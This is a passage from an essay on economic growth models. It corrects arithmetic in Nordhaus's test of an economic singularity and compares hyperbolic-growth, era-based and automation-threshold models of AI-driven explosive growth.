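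He then tried to estimate how large the error could be. American buyers spent $1,217 billion on domestic information technology in 2002, about 11% of GDP, and businesses accounted for 77% of that. Mismeasuring business purchases does not remove productivity gains from the national total. If an airline uses a free internet service to schedule its aircraft better, it flies more passengers with the same fleet, and the gain appears in the airline industry's productivity. Only the remaining 23%, about 2.5% of GDP, goes directly to consumers, where the statistics can miss gains entirely.

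Nordhaus assumes, as an upper bound, that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percentage points a year. He concludes that they would then underestimate national productivity growth by 0.025% a year, too little to matter. But the products make up 2.5% of GDP, so the underestimate would be 0.25 points, ten times his figure. The January 2017 revision still gives 0.025%, although Nordhaus does a similar calculation correctly in the same appendix, where he multiplies an error of 2 points a year by the 2.3% of consumer spending that goes on telecommunications and reports 0.05%.

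The correct figure is large enough to matter. TFP grew by only about 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014, so an error of 0.25 points would mean growth was a quarter higher than reported. An error that size is also as large as the whole acceleration the model might produce in its first two decades.

Free services are a separate problem. GDP counts goods at their market price, so a free weather forecast on a phone adds nothing to it, even though people value the forecast. Nordhaus objects that GDP also misses some of the value of older inventions. He cites the economist Robert Gordon's argument that the unmeasured value of innovations such as electricity, anaesthetics and indoor plumbing is far greater than that of information technology. He adds that trying to count the full benefit of necessities soon produces absurd totals, because the value of having any water at all is the value of staying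 alive.

Even so, he offered an estimate based on time. He assumed that the average adult spent 1.5 hours a day on the internet, one-third of it for personal purposes. He valued an hour at $18 and subtracted half for the activity it replaced, leaving a net gain of $9. For 245 million adults, he put the total at slightly above $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of GDP. Spread over the twenty years since 1995, that adds 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

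These inputs give a total of about $402 billion, close to three times his figure. Half an hour a day at $9 an hour is $4.50, or about $1,640 a year, for each of 245 million people. Nordhaus may therefore have applied the one-third for personal use twice. The corrected total is about 2.1% of GDP and adds roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. He left the calculation out of the 2017 revision.

Together, the two corrected estimates come to about 0.35 percentage points a year, compared with 0.065 in the original. This could account for about a third of the slowdown in private-sector wage growth, from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% in 2000–13, if nothing had been mismeasured in the 1990s. That is unrealistic, since computers and phones were improving rapidly then too. The errors weaken his claim that mismeasurement "hardly makes a dent" in the slowdown. But correcting them still doesn't support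 the prediction of a nearby singularity, because an extra third of a point leaves economic growth far below 20% a year.

In the revision, Nordhaus added a more direct check on business uses. If firms' computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, firms would be producing more than their recorded inputs could explain, and TFP growth would jump in industries that use information technology. He compared TFP growth in 1987–2000 and 2000–14 and found that it rose in 14 of the 34 industries and sectors he lists and fell in 20. Computers and electronics stood out with 7.6% a year over the whole period, but growth there slowed from 11.0% to 4.5%. Some information businesses did accelerate, including broadcasting, publishing (which includes software) and data processing, but he found no general pattern of acceleration. The check is persuasive for business purchases, but it cannot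 detect gains that go directly to consumers, which were the main point of dispute.

### Hanson's challenge and the forum replies

Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, took the 2015 results as evidence against the model. In his reading, the best estimates for four of the six supply-side predictions have the opposite sign to the one the model requires, and the evidence that σ for capital and labour is below one counts further against it. He did not conclude that a singularity is impossible, since there are many other ways to model one. He praised the paper for setting a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a "concrete simple economic model of singularity that better fits the data".

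One reader of the blog questioned whether more computing must be worth more. If cheap computing helps people find better ways to use energy and materials, each calculation may keep much of its value, but if companies and nations mostly use it to outdo one another, the value of a calculation could halve every year or fall even faster, which would be a case of σ below one.

After the paper's publication in 2021, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum started a thread, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, to ask whether its tests were a good check on forecasts of advanced AI. One commenter thought they offered two pieces of evidence against an early singularity: productivity was not speeding up, and trends in capital and information technology suggested a wait of a century or more. Based only on economic arguments like these, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity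 by 2100 below 50%, while still giving some weight to one arriving soon.

That conclusion is much milder than "not near", and the thread contains reasons for the difference. The same commenter said that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and makes strong assumptions about how technology changes. Others compared his work with that of David Roodman, who fitted a curve to the long history of world output and projected an acceleration. Max Daniel, another participant, did not think Nordhaus's method was inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's. Roodman's model includes random shocks but specifies little about causes, while Nordhaus's specifies the inputs to production but has no comparable treatment of chance.

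The commenter also suggested how the two might fit together. Periods of acceleration tend to cluster, and so do periods of stagnation, so after several slow decades we should expect more. The commenter guessed that this could delay Roodman's projected acceleration by at least 20 to 40 years. A second possibility was that population growth drove past accelerations and will not do so again. Both arguments need evidence from a much longer period than Nordhaus used, and neither depends on the price of computing.

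### What a better model has to explain

A model that meets Hanson's challenge must allow growth to rise sharply in future and also produce the following pattern in the American data that Nordhaus examined:

- The price of computing fell by about half every year for seven decades, with no lasting acceleration in productivity.
- Information-processing equipment, adjusted for quality, outgrew output by a shrinking margin: 6.4% a year in 1960–90, 5.5% in 1990–2000 and 3.9% in 2000–12.
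- Software's share of private capital more than doubled after 1990, while the share of computers fell.
- Capital's share of income rose after 2000, although the quality-adjusted capital stock grew no faster than output.
- Wages grew more slowly after 2000 than in the decade before.

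## The case from past accelerations of growth

Nordhaus tested his model on less than a century of American data. Some economists think this is too short a record, because world output has grown faster and faster over the past 10,000 years. A few slow decades could be a pause in that acceleration, and earlier pauses have lasted longer.

### The mathematics of hyperbolic growth

The simplest version of this view makes growth depend on the size of the economy:

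dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here dY/dt is how much output rises per year, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b, so growth is exponential if b is zero and hyperbolic if b is above zero.

To find the path of output, we collect the Y terms on one side and integrate from the starting level, Y₀:

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero when t = Y₀^(−b)/(ab). At that moment output is infinite. The starting growth rate, g₀, is aY₀^b, so the wait simplifies to

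years until infinity = 1/(b × g₀)

Suppose output is growing by 3% a year and b is 0.55, the value Roodman (2020) estimated from 12,000 years of world output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Output becomes infinite after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so growth rises to 4.4% a year after one doubling and 6.4% after two. Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, and the first four take 19, 13, 9 and 6 years. Growth reaches 30% a year after about 55 years, when output is 66 times its starting level.

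### Von Foerster's doomsday

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to world population in 1960, using 24 estimates that covered about 2,000 years. Crowding slows growth in most species because animals compete for food, but the three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their best fit had b very close to 1, which makes population roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until Friday, 13 November 2026, when it becomes infinite. Von Foerster did not really believe this would happen, as Time (1960) reported.

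Population kept up with the curve for three decades. In 1994, halfway to the predicted date, it was still above the curve, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But its growth rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and was falling. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when the actual population was below 8 billion. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

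The date was also much less certain than von Foerster and his colleagues' margin of five and a half years either way implied. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a date around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well if the curve's exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

### Kremer's loop from people to ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic reason for the equation. In his model, output depends on technology (A), population (p) and a fixed amount of land, which he sets equal to one:

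Y = A × p^α

Because α is below one, each person produces less when more people share the same land. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows whenever income per person is above the level at which births and deaths balance. The extra people push income back down to that level, so better technology increases the population without permanently raising income per person. If land's share of income, 1 − α, is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

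More people also produce more ideas. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. The population growth rate is then proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with b equal to 1. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, b falls to about two-thirds, but growth is still hyperbolic.

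By Kremer's figures, annual population growth was 0.0003% a million years ago, 0.06% around AD 1 and 2.0% in the 1960s. Across all 37 periods in his data, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. Leaving out the periods before 200 BC gives almost the same result, 0.54.

He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, had faster growth in technology and population. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on fitting a curve to world totals.

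Kremer argues against the alternative explanation that technology accelerated without help from a growing population. He says this would fit the ancient record only if a doubling of technology made its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

Von Foerster's failed forecast does not refute Kremer's model, because Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once they become rich enough. As population grows, technology eventually improves faster than population can respond, so income rises and population growth falls. The growth model in Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, can also match thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries.

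### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman used gross world product instead of population, because he thought it was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

Roodman also added random shocks, whose effects last because growth depends on output. A plague that cuts output also slows later growth, while an early invention makes later ones come sooner. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he describes twenty simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BC. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BC in one and is still finite in AD 5000 in others.

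In simulations that start from 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped that the shocks would make infinity possible but not inevitable. That figure assumes the equation keeps holding, which it cannot do all the way to infinity, so it is very weak evidence about the real chance of an explosion. Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration, but he also simulates an economy that booms, exhausts its natural resources and collapses.

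Roodman's theoretical argument is more persuasive than the date. His model lets people reinvest output in every input, whereas standard models fix the growth of labour and technology in advance. He starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If each input doubles over a generation, output rises to 4, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. With four times as much output to reinvest, each input then gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. Tripling all the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36.

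The same thing can happen when ideas become harder to find, because a richer economy can spend more looking for them. But the example assumes that output can create more workers, which is no longer true in rich countries.

### Hanson's separate eras

Robin Hanson sees a series of steady eras in the same history, with abrupt changes between them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he describes three economic eras:

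| Era | Time to double | Doublings so far | Speed-up from the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 | About 60 times |

Each change took less time than one doubling in the era before it. If the next follows the same pattern, Hanson expects the world economy to double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower pace, with a doubling about every three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). Either pace would be far above every threshold used to define explosive growth. He thinks only an innovation that replaced or greatly improved human labour could cause such a jump.

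Hanson's model and Roodman's differ most in what we should see before a growth explosion. If growth is hyperbolic, as in Roodman's model, the growth rate should already be rising noticeably. In Hanson's model, the growth rate is roughly steady within each era, so decades without acceleration are normal even shortly before a jump. If the next jump were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first unusual growth.

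Three eras give only two changes, which differ in size by a factor of four, so we cannot infer much from them about the size of a third or whether there will be one. Hanson also compares the number of doublings in each era and concludes that the next change may be overdue. Adding the growth of animal brains, which he says doubled 16 times before humans appeared, moves the expected date to about 2075. He calls these earlier eras very speculative, and it is unclear why brains and economies should follow the same rule. He argues that it would be foolish either to ignore these patterns or to expect all of them to continue.

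### Davidson's broken loop

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses Kremer's loop to explain both the long acceleration of growth and its end. He dates the end to about 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer led to more people. Societies could still reinvest in capital and technology, but those two alone did not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating. The 1880 date fits only the leading economies, because world population growth continued to speed up until the 1960s.

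Since then, in his account, the number of researchers has grown while new ideas have become harder to find, and the two effects have roughly balanced. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that models of this kind explain recent steady growth.

AI could restore the loop if it can do people's work in both production and research, because output would then pay for more AI systems as it once supported more people. The blogger Scott Alexander made an earlier version of the argument in an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2019), and he credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

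In Davidson's argument, explosive growth depends on AI replacing people in this way. If it cannot, the same models imply that growth will slow, because population growth is slowing and growth in the number of researchers will probably slow too. Davidson therefore considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century.

Davidson's explanation of steady growth faces two main challenges. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per head hardly changed. Davidson's account can accommodate this because it depends on the number of researchers, which has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, but that number cannot grow faster than the population forever.

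The other challenge is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, which produces steady growth without relying on population growth. New firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, which cancels the increasing returns. If the model is right, restoring the loop might not speed up growth at all. Davidson objects that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, whereas many industries have become more concentrated. The model still made him slightly more confident that long-run growth will be steady.

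### How much the ancient data can show

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so it has to be estimated from population and income per head. Historians base population estimates for years after 200 BC mainly on written sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and estimates for earlier years on archaeology and anthropology. Hanson (2000) explains that the economic historian Brad De Long filled in missing periods by inferring income per head from population growth, using a relationship that seemed to hold between about 1850 and 1950. His series is partly circular as evidence that larger economies grow faster, because his output estimates depend partly on population growth.

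The models' agreement adds less support than it seems to, because Kremer, De Long and Hanson all used the same population estimates from 10,000 BC onwards. Before 1800, Roodman's output series also mostly tracks population, because most people lived close to subsistence. De Long warns, in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, that population estimates can agree and still be wrong.

Kremer replies that random errors should make his result harder to find. If historians underestimate the population in one period, growth over the next period looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth, which is the opposite of what his model predicts. He also argues that the historians who made the estimates thought population levelled off between major inventions, so they had no reason to adjust their figures to fit his model.

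The acceleration is too large to be an error. If world output had always grown by 3% a year, output in about 1660 would have been as low as Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BC. The shape of the acceleration is much less certain. In Kremer's table, population growth falls from 0.14% a year around 1000 BC to zero between AD 200 and 400, and does not exceed the earlier rate until after AD 1000. This pattern does not fit a smooth curve well, but it supports the claim that growth can slow for many centuries and then accelerate again.

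### The miss in recent growth

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. If the model were right, actual output would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulated results. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles.

In 2019, 28 years before the model's date of infinite output, the waiting-time formula with b at 0.55 implies that output should have been growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. Output had actually doubled since 2000, which is about 3.6% a year. The model overshoots because its growth rate depends on the level of output, not on how fast output has grown recently. Starting from 3.6% with the same b moves the date of infinity from 2047 to about 2070.

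The model has fitted poorly for the past 60 years, which account for between an eighth and a fifth of the growth it is meant to explain. Output rose about 46,000-fold over the 12,000-year series, or about fifteen and a half doublings, and two or three of those came in that period. The period is only half a percent of the series by time, but doublings are a fairer measure than years because growth in the model depends on the size of the economy, not on the date. A curve on which growth peaked around 1960 and has declined since would fit these recent doublings better.

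Roodman accepts that growth has been slower and steadier than his model implies, but he thinks it is hard to know whether this is permanent or a century-long pause. Growth jumped in the nineteenth century by more than his smooth curve predicts, then levelled off while the curve kept rising. Hanson's eras follow the same pattern, and Davidson's broken loop could explain why growth levelled off. The recent data are therefore stronger evidence against a single curve, and its 2047 date, than against another acceleration.

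### How the models compare with the American data

The table below sets the three models against the facts that a better model than Nordhaus's has to explain.

| Fact to explain | Roodman's single curve | Hanson's eras | Davidson's broken loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth could still rise sharply | Yes, by about 2047 | Yes, at an uncertain date | Yes, if AI can replace people in production and research |
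| Computing became cheaper without a lasting rise in productivity growth | No, growth should already have risen | Yes, growth is steady within an era | Yes, cheap computing does not replace researchers until machines can do their work |
| Wages grew more slowly after 2000 | No | Not explained | Partly, if ideas became harder to find faster than research effort grew |
| Information equipment outgrew output by a shrinking margin | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained |
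| Software's share of capital rose while that of computers fell | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained |
| Capital's share of income rose without more capital relative to output | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained |

The bottom three rows are blank because these models treat the economy as a whole and do not separate computers from other capital. Hanson's eras do well on productivity partly because they are compatible with almost any number of slow decades before a jump. Davidson's account is easier to test because it identifies what has to change first. AI systems must do enough of the work of researchers and other workers that buying more of them has the same effect as adding people.

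## The case that growth jumps only when machines replace workers

Davidson argues that growth depends on whether machines can do people's work. If so, decades of cheaper computing need not have sped up growth. Several economists have built models in which computers mostly help workers at first, and growth stays near its usual rate. In these models, growth jumps once machines can do nearly all the work themselves, because an economy can build machines far faster than its population can grow.

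### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Carriages made horses more useful, but cars replaced them. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, borrows this comparison to explain how computers could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. His production function, with the values he chooses, is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. L is labour, which can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. The price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Nobody builds an intelligent machine while it costs more than the worker it would replace. Once it is cheap enough, firms build as many as they can use. Steady growth is then

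growth of Y = (growth of A + a × population growth + c × 35%) / (0.5 − c)

where a is the exponent on human labour and c is the exponent on everything that computers do. Hanson assumes that A grows by 1% a year and population by 1.5%. Before machines replace workers, a is 0.25 and c is 0.02, so output grows by 4.3% a year. Afterwards a is zero and c is 0.27, and growth is 45% a year, enough to double output every 18 months. Computers get cheaper at the same rate throughout. Growth jumps because that rate now applies to labour as well.

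Hanson overstates his own result when he describes computers as mostly irrelevant to growth in the first phase. Without ordinary computers, the same formula gives growth of 2.75% instead of 4.3%. But their contribution is constant, so growth doesn't accelerate in this phase.

Wages rise with output per person in the first phase and fall as fast as computer prices in the second. People could still get richer if they owned the machines. If customers insist on humans for some jobs, so that a falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages keep rising.

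In this version every job becomes automatable at once. Hanson also works out a gradual version, in which people have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. He supposes the advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th-percentile one. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three-quarters in four years, if output per person grew by 22% a year. That growth rate assumes part of what the model is meant to explain, but even at today's 2% the shift would take only six years. The size of the gap between jobs matters more, because a hundredfold gap would stretch the shift to about 16 years.

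Hanson defended such extreme growth rates by citing his projection, based on past eras, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He considered the date highly uncertain, and it has passed without such a change.

### The task model

Growth economists now usually study automation with a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the model shows how automation can continue while growth and income shares stay steady, because the tasks that are hard to automate limit the gains from automating the others.

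The arithmetic is simple if σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Suppose machines do a fraction m of the tasks, and capital and labour are each spread evenly over their own tasks. Then

1/Y = m²/K + (1 − m)²/L

If machines are so plentiful that their tasks never limit output, the first term vanishes and output is L/(1 − m)². Halving the number of tasks left to people therefore quadruples output. The effect on growth depends on whether firms automate a fixed number of tasks each year or a fixed share of those that remain. The table uses 1% a year in both cases.

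| Tasks still done by people | Output (start = 1) | Years taken, 1% of original tasks a year | Growth at that point | Years taken, 1% of remaining tasks a year | Growth at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 50% | 4 | 50 | 4% | 69 | 2% |
| 25% | 16 | 75 | 8% | 139 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 20% | 230 | 2% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 40% | 300 | 2% |

On the first path, growth passes 30% a year only after 93 years, when people do less than 7% of the original tasks. On the second, automation is never complete and growth stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu's simulations also show that automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating the first, because it removes the last limits on output.

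The task model also explains how capital's share of income could rise after 2000 without more capital relative to output, which Nordhaus's model could not. With σ at 0.5, capital's share equals m² × Y/K. If K/Y is constant, the share rises from 35% to 40% when machines take on 7% more tasks, for example 53.5% of all tasks instead of 50%. Workers then receive a smaller share of output, so wages also grow more slowly. Faster automation should also have raised productivity growth, unless the machines were barely cheaper than the workers they replaced.

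### Growth after full automation

When machines do every task, the labour term disappears and output is proportional to capital. Growth then follows from saving:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The United States produced about $20 trillion in 2019 with $70 trillion of capital, or 29 cents a year per dollar of capital. At that ratio, a fully automated economy that saves 20% of its output would grow by 5.7% a year before depreciation. Explosive growth would therefore require both full automation and machines that produce much more per dollar than capital does today.

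Erdil and Besiroglu argue that replacing workers with AI could cause explosive growth, because an AI worker might be very cheap. From a rough estimate of the human brain's computation, 10^15 operations per second, and the price of a leading AI chip, the H100, they estimate that an AI system that does one person's work would cost about $15,000. In their production function, with a labour exponent of 0.7, a dollar of capital would then produce about $1.50 a year. Saving 20% of output would give growth of 30% a year, which just reaches their threshold for explosive growth. The calculation holds technology constant, so the jump comes only from adding AI workers and capital.

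The result is fragile in two ways. First, the main calculation treats depreciation as negligible. But their estimate of chip prices assumes that a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the AI workforce would wear out each year. With depreciation of 30% and saving of 20%, growth is zero. They reply that doubling the saving rate to 40%, as some East Asian economies have done, would restore growth.

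The other problem is that the AI workers have little equipment. American workers in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital each, counting buildings and machinery. In this example, the investment mix that maximises growth gives each AI worker $6,400 of capital besides its chips. The formula allows this because it sets σ between labour and other capital at one, whereas Gechert and colleagues' corrected estimate is 0.3. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with that value.

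| Cost of an AI worker | Growth with σ at 1, no depreciation | Growth with σ at 1, 30% depreciation | Growth with σ at 0.3, no depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | Below zero | 5% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 0% | 8% |
| $1,500 | 151% | 121% | 9% |

All three columns assume a 20% saving rate. The top row assumes the brain performs ten times as many operations, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices. The bottom row shows what cheaper chips could do. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which would cut costs tenfold in a little over eight years. With σ at 0.3, however, growth would stay below 10% a year even if AI workers were free, because factories and equipment would be scarce.

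Better technology could overcome that scarcity. If AI also does research, growth can keep accelerating from a modest start. Erdil and Besiroglu make this argument using an estimate, derived from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that 1% more research effort raises technology by 0.32% in the long run. Given that estimate, growth is hyperbolic if doubling every input that investment can increase, while technology stays constant, raises output by more than 60%. Ordinary estimates of returns to scale are well above that.

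They also consider whether an economy could use so many extra workers. Doubling a country's population might double output without making anyone richer, but if the extra workers are AIs, each existing person would have to consume many times more. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times with no new technology. So consumption has room to grow, though more workers would not increase the supply of some things rich people buy, such as land in a good location.

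### Hardware and software in the American economy

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) divides what production needs into physical action, called hardware, and instructions, called software. Hardware includes human muscle as well as machines, and software includes human thought as well as computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but the two categories complement each other. The Industrial Revolution let machines take over physical action, while people still supplied the instructions. Computers have begun to take over the instructions too.

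Growiec and colleagues measured hardware and software for 1968–2019. They used an American database of nearly 1,000 occupations to split working time into manual and cognitive tasks. They counted all buildings as hardware and all intellectual property as software. They split 25 types of equipment between the two according to who uses them, assuming that people in manual jobs use equipment with less software.

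| Input | Growth per year | Contribution to output growth of 2.71% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human physical labour | 0.8% | 0.17 points |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 0.64 points |
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 1.13 points |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 0.75 points |

Software, broadly defined, grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. The bottom two rows include an assumed 1.5% a year of technical progress, which makes human cognitive work look more important than the growth in working hours alone would.

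They infer that human thought and digital software have so far been complements, with σ at 0.36. But they chose this value to match average growth, labour's share of income and the wage premium for cognitive work, rather than estimating it from changes in prices. Aum and Shin estimated the elasticity of substitution between software and labour at 1.6 for Korean firms. If that figure also holds for cognitive work in America, the switch from complements to substitutes has already begun there without a jump in growth.

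It is also uncertain how much capital should count as software. Growiec and colleagues put software at 48% of American capital in 2019, whereas Nordhaus put information-processing equipment and intellectual property together at 10.1% of private capital in 2012. Much of the gap arises because Growiec and colleagues count part of other equipment, including aircraft and furniture, as software. When they used German data to allow the tasks within each job to change over time, digital software's contribution to growth rose from 28% to 47%, and the contribution of human physical labour was slightly negative.

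The forecast by Growiec and colleagues depends on whether software can eventually do every cognitive task. If people remain essential for some of them, growth stays near today's rate or slows. If software can do them all, copies of AI systems can do this work wherever there is computing power to run them, and hardware becomes the scarce input. They treat full automation as their baseline and expect output eventually to grow as fast as computing power, at 20–30% a year. They take that rate from Moore's Law, the historical trend in computing. In their model, growth after full automation instead depends on saving and on output per unit of hardware, as in the calculation above.

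### What sets the pace of automation

In the task model, the jump in growth depends on how automation proceeds, which the modeller can simply assume. Later modellers have tried to explain it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do harder ones as computing power grows. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, machines eventually reach it and automation is complete; otherwise, some work may always remain for people. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, also includes the decision to invest. Spending on chips and research automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more spending.

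In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the limiting input is data. People and machines generate data as they perform a task, and the data make capital better at that task. Firms switch to machines when they become cheaper than workers, so workers generate data that help machines replace them. If the capital stock is fixed, automation slows down. In one simulation, it tapers off after machines have taken over about 95% of tasks, because each addition to the data improves the machines less than the one before.

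Capital accumulation changes the result. Near full automation, growth is at least the rate that the saving formula above gives when output per unit of capital is set to A, which is now the productivity of capital. If A rises with output, so does the growth rate. The paper proves that the economy follows a path on which a 1% rise in output raises A by ω%, and that output becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive ω. Growth on this path follows the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, with b equal to ω.

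A finite wait can still be very long. Ignoring depreciation, the earlier formula implies that an economy growing by 3% a year would take about 330 years to reach infinity if ω were 0.1. Without an estimate of ω, the theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an explosion this century.

In Nordhaus's model, growth explodes only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above one. In the paper's data model, capital and labour can be complements at every moment before the explosion, because people still do tasks that the machines depend on. As machines take over those tasks, labour stops limiting output. An estimate of σ from past data therefore reflects the tasks people did at the time and may not hold once machines can do more of them.

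### What we should see before the jump

These models predict almost nothing unusual in aggregate data while people still do most of the work. Growth is a steady 4.3% in Hanson's example and 2% in the task model with a fixed rate of automation. Nordhaus's extrapolations of past trends therefore cannot refute them.

Slow growth since 2000 cannot support the threshold models either. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a threshold model and a model in which growth never jumps, and that slow growth since 2000 had a 90% chance under the first and a 95% chance under the second. Seeing slow growth lowers the probability of the threshold model from 50% to 49%. If the first model had instead predicted smooth acceleration, with only a 10% chance of slow growth, its probability would have fallen to about 10%. Roodman's curve lost credibility this way because it predicted acceleration. Support for a threshold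 model has to come from evidence about the threshold itself.

In Hanson's model, the most direct evidence is how the cost of a machine that can do a job compares with the wage of the person who does it now. The price of a calculation is a much weaker guide. In his gradual version, computers' share of jobs should also rise for some years before computers do most of the work.

Growiec and colleagues propose watching how AI affects labour's share of income. Better AI should raise that share while software and human thought are complements and lower it once they become substitutes. Labour's share has been falling since the 1980s, long before capable AI, so researchers would have to separate AI's effect from those of market power and housing.

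*Data-Driven Automation* suggests looking at individual industries. Machines may take over a few industries that share useful data, such as software development, while people still do nearly all the work elsewhere. Stronger data sharing within that group can even delay automation elsewhere, because capital earns more by staying in the group. Rapid automation of programming would fit this model but would not show that the rest of the economy was about to follow.

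Erdil and Besiroglu expect at most 30 to 40 years between the first noticeable effect of AI on the economy and full automation. In the table of tasks above, growth has doubled by the time machines do half of the original tasks. If automation proceeds at that steady pace, some warning of full automation should appear in aggregate data, though possibly only after decades of ordinary growth.

### Regulation, physical inputs and delays

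Even if AI could do all the work, governments might not allow it. They could limit the computing power used to train AI, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or restrict the use of copyrighted training data. Erdil and Besiroglu give regulation a 10–33% chance of preventing explosive growth. They think the gains would be so large that countries would struggle to jointly maintain restrictions for decades, and that better algorithms would make powerful systems cheaper to train and harder to monitor.

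Their historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left despite the bans. This shows how hard it is to stop technology from spreading abroad, but a domestic rule that a doctor must approve each diagnosis is easier to enforce. Such rules would probably delay explosive growth more than prevent it, unless most large economies adopted them. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce over three-quarters of the total after ten years.

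Land, energy and materials could also run short. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and that built-up land covers 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres. If land use rose in proportion to output, output could grow 67-fold before habitable land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. Land would therefore limit how long explosive growth could last but would not rule it out.

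These totals give little indication of how fast people could build power stations, mines and electricity grids. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at 15%, so explosive growth would need only twice that peak. But China could copy technology and buy equipment from richer countries, which an economy at the frontier cannot do. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of growth and the risk of human extinction from AI, accept that energy supply, grids and cooling could slow AI down. They assume that investment will overcome these limits, so their forecast of 20–30% growth is not evidence against the objection.

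Robots raise a similar difficulty. The $15,000 figure for an AI worker covers only a computer, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot for tasks such as welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would give growth of about 7% a year before depreciation, instead of 30%. They expect robots to become much cheaper as production expands, and much office work doesn't need a robot.

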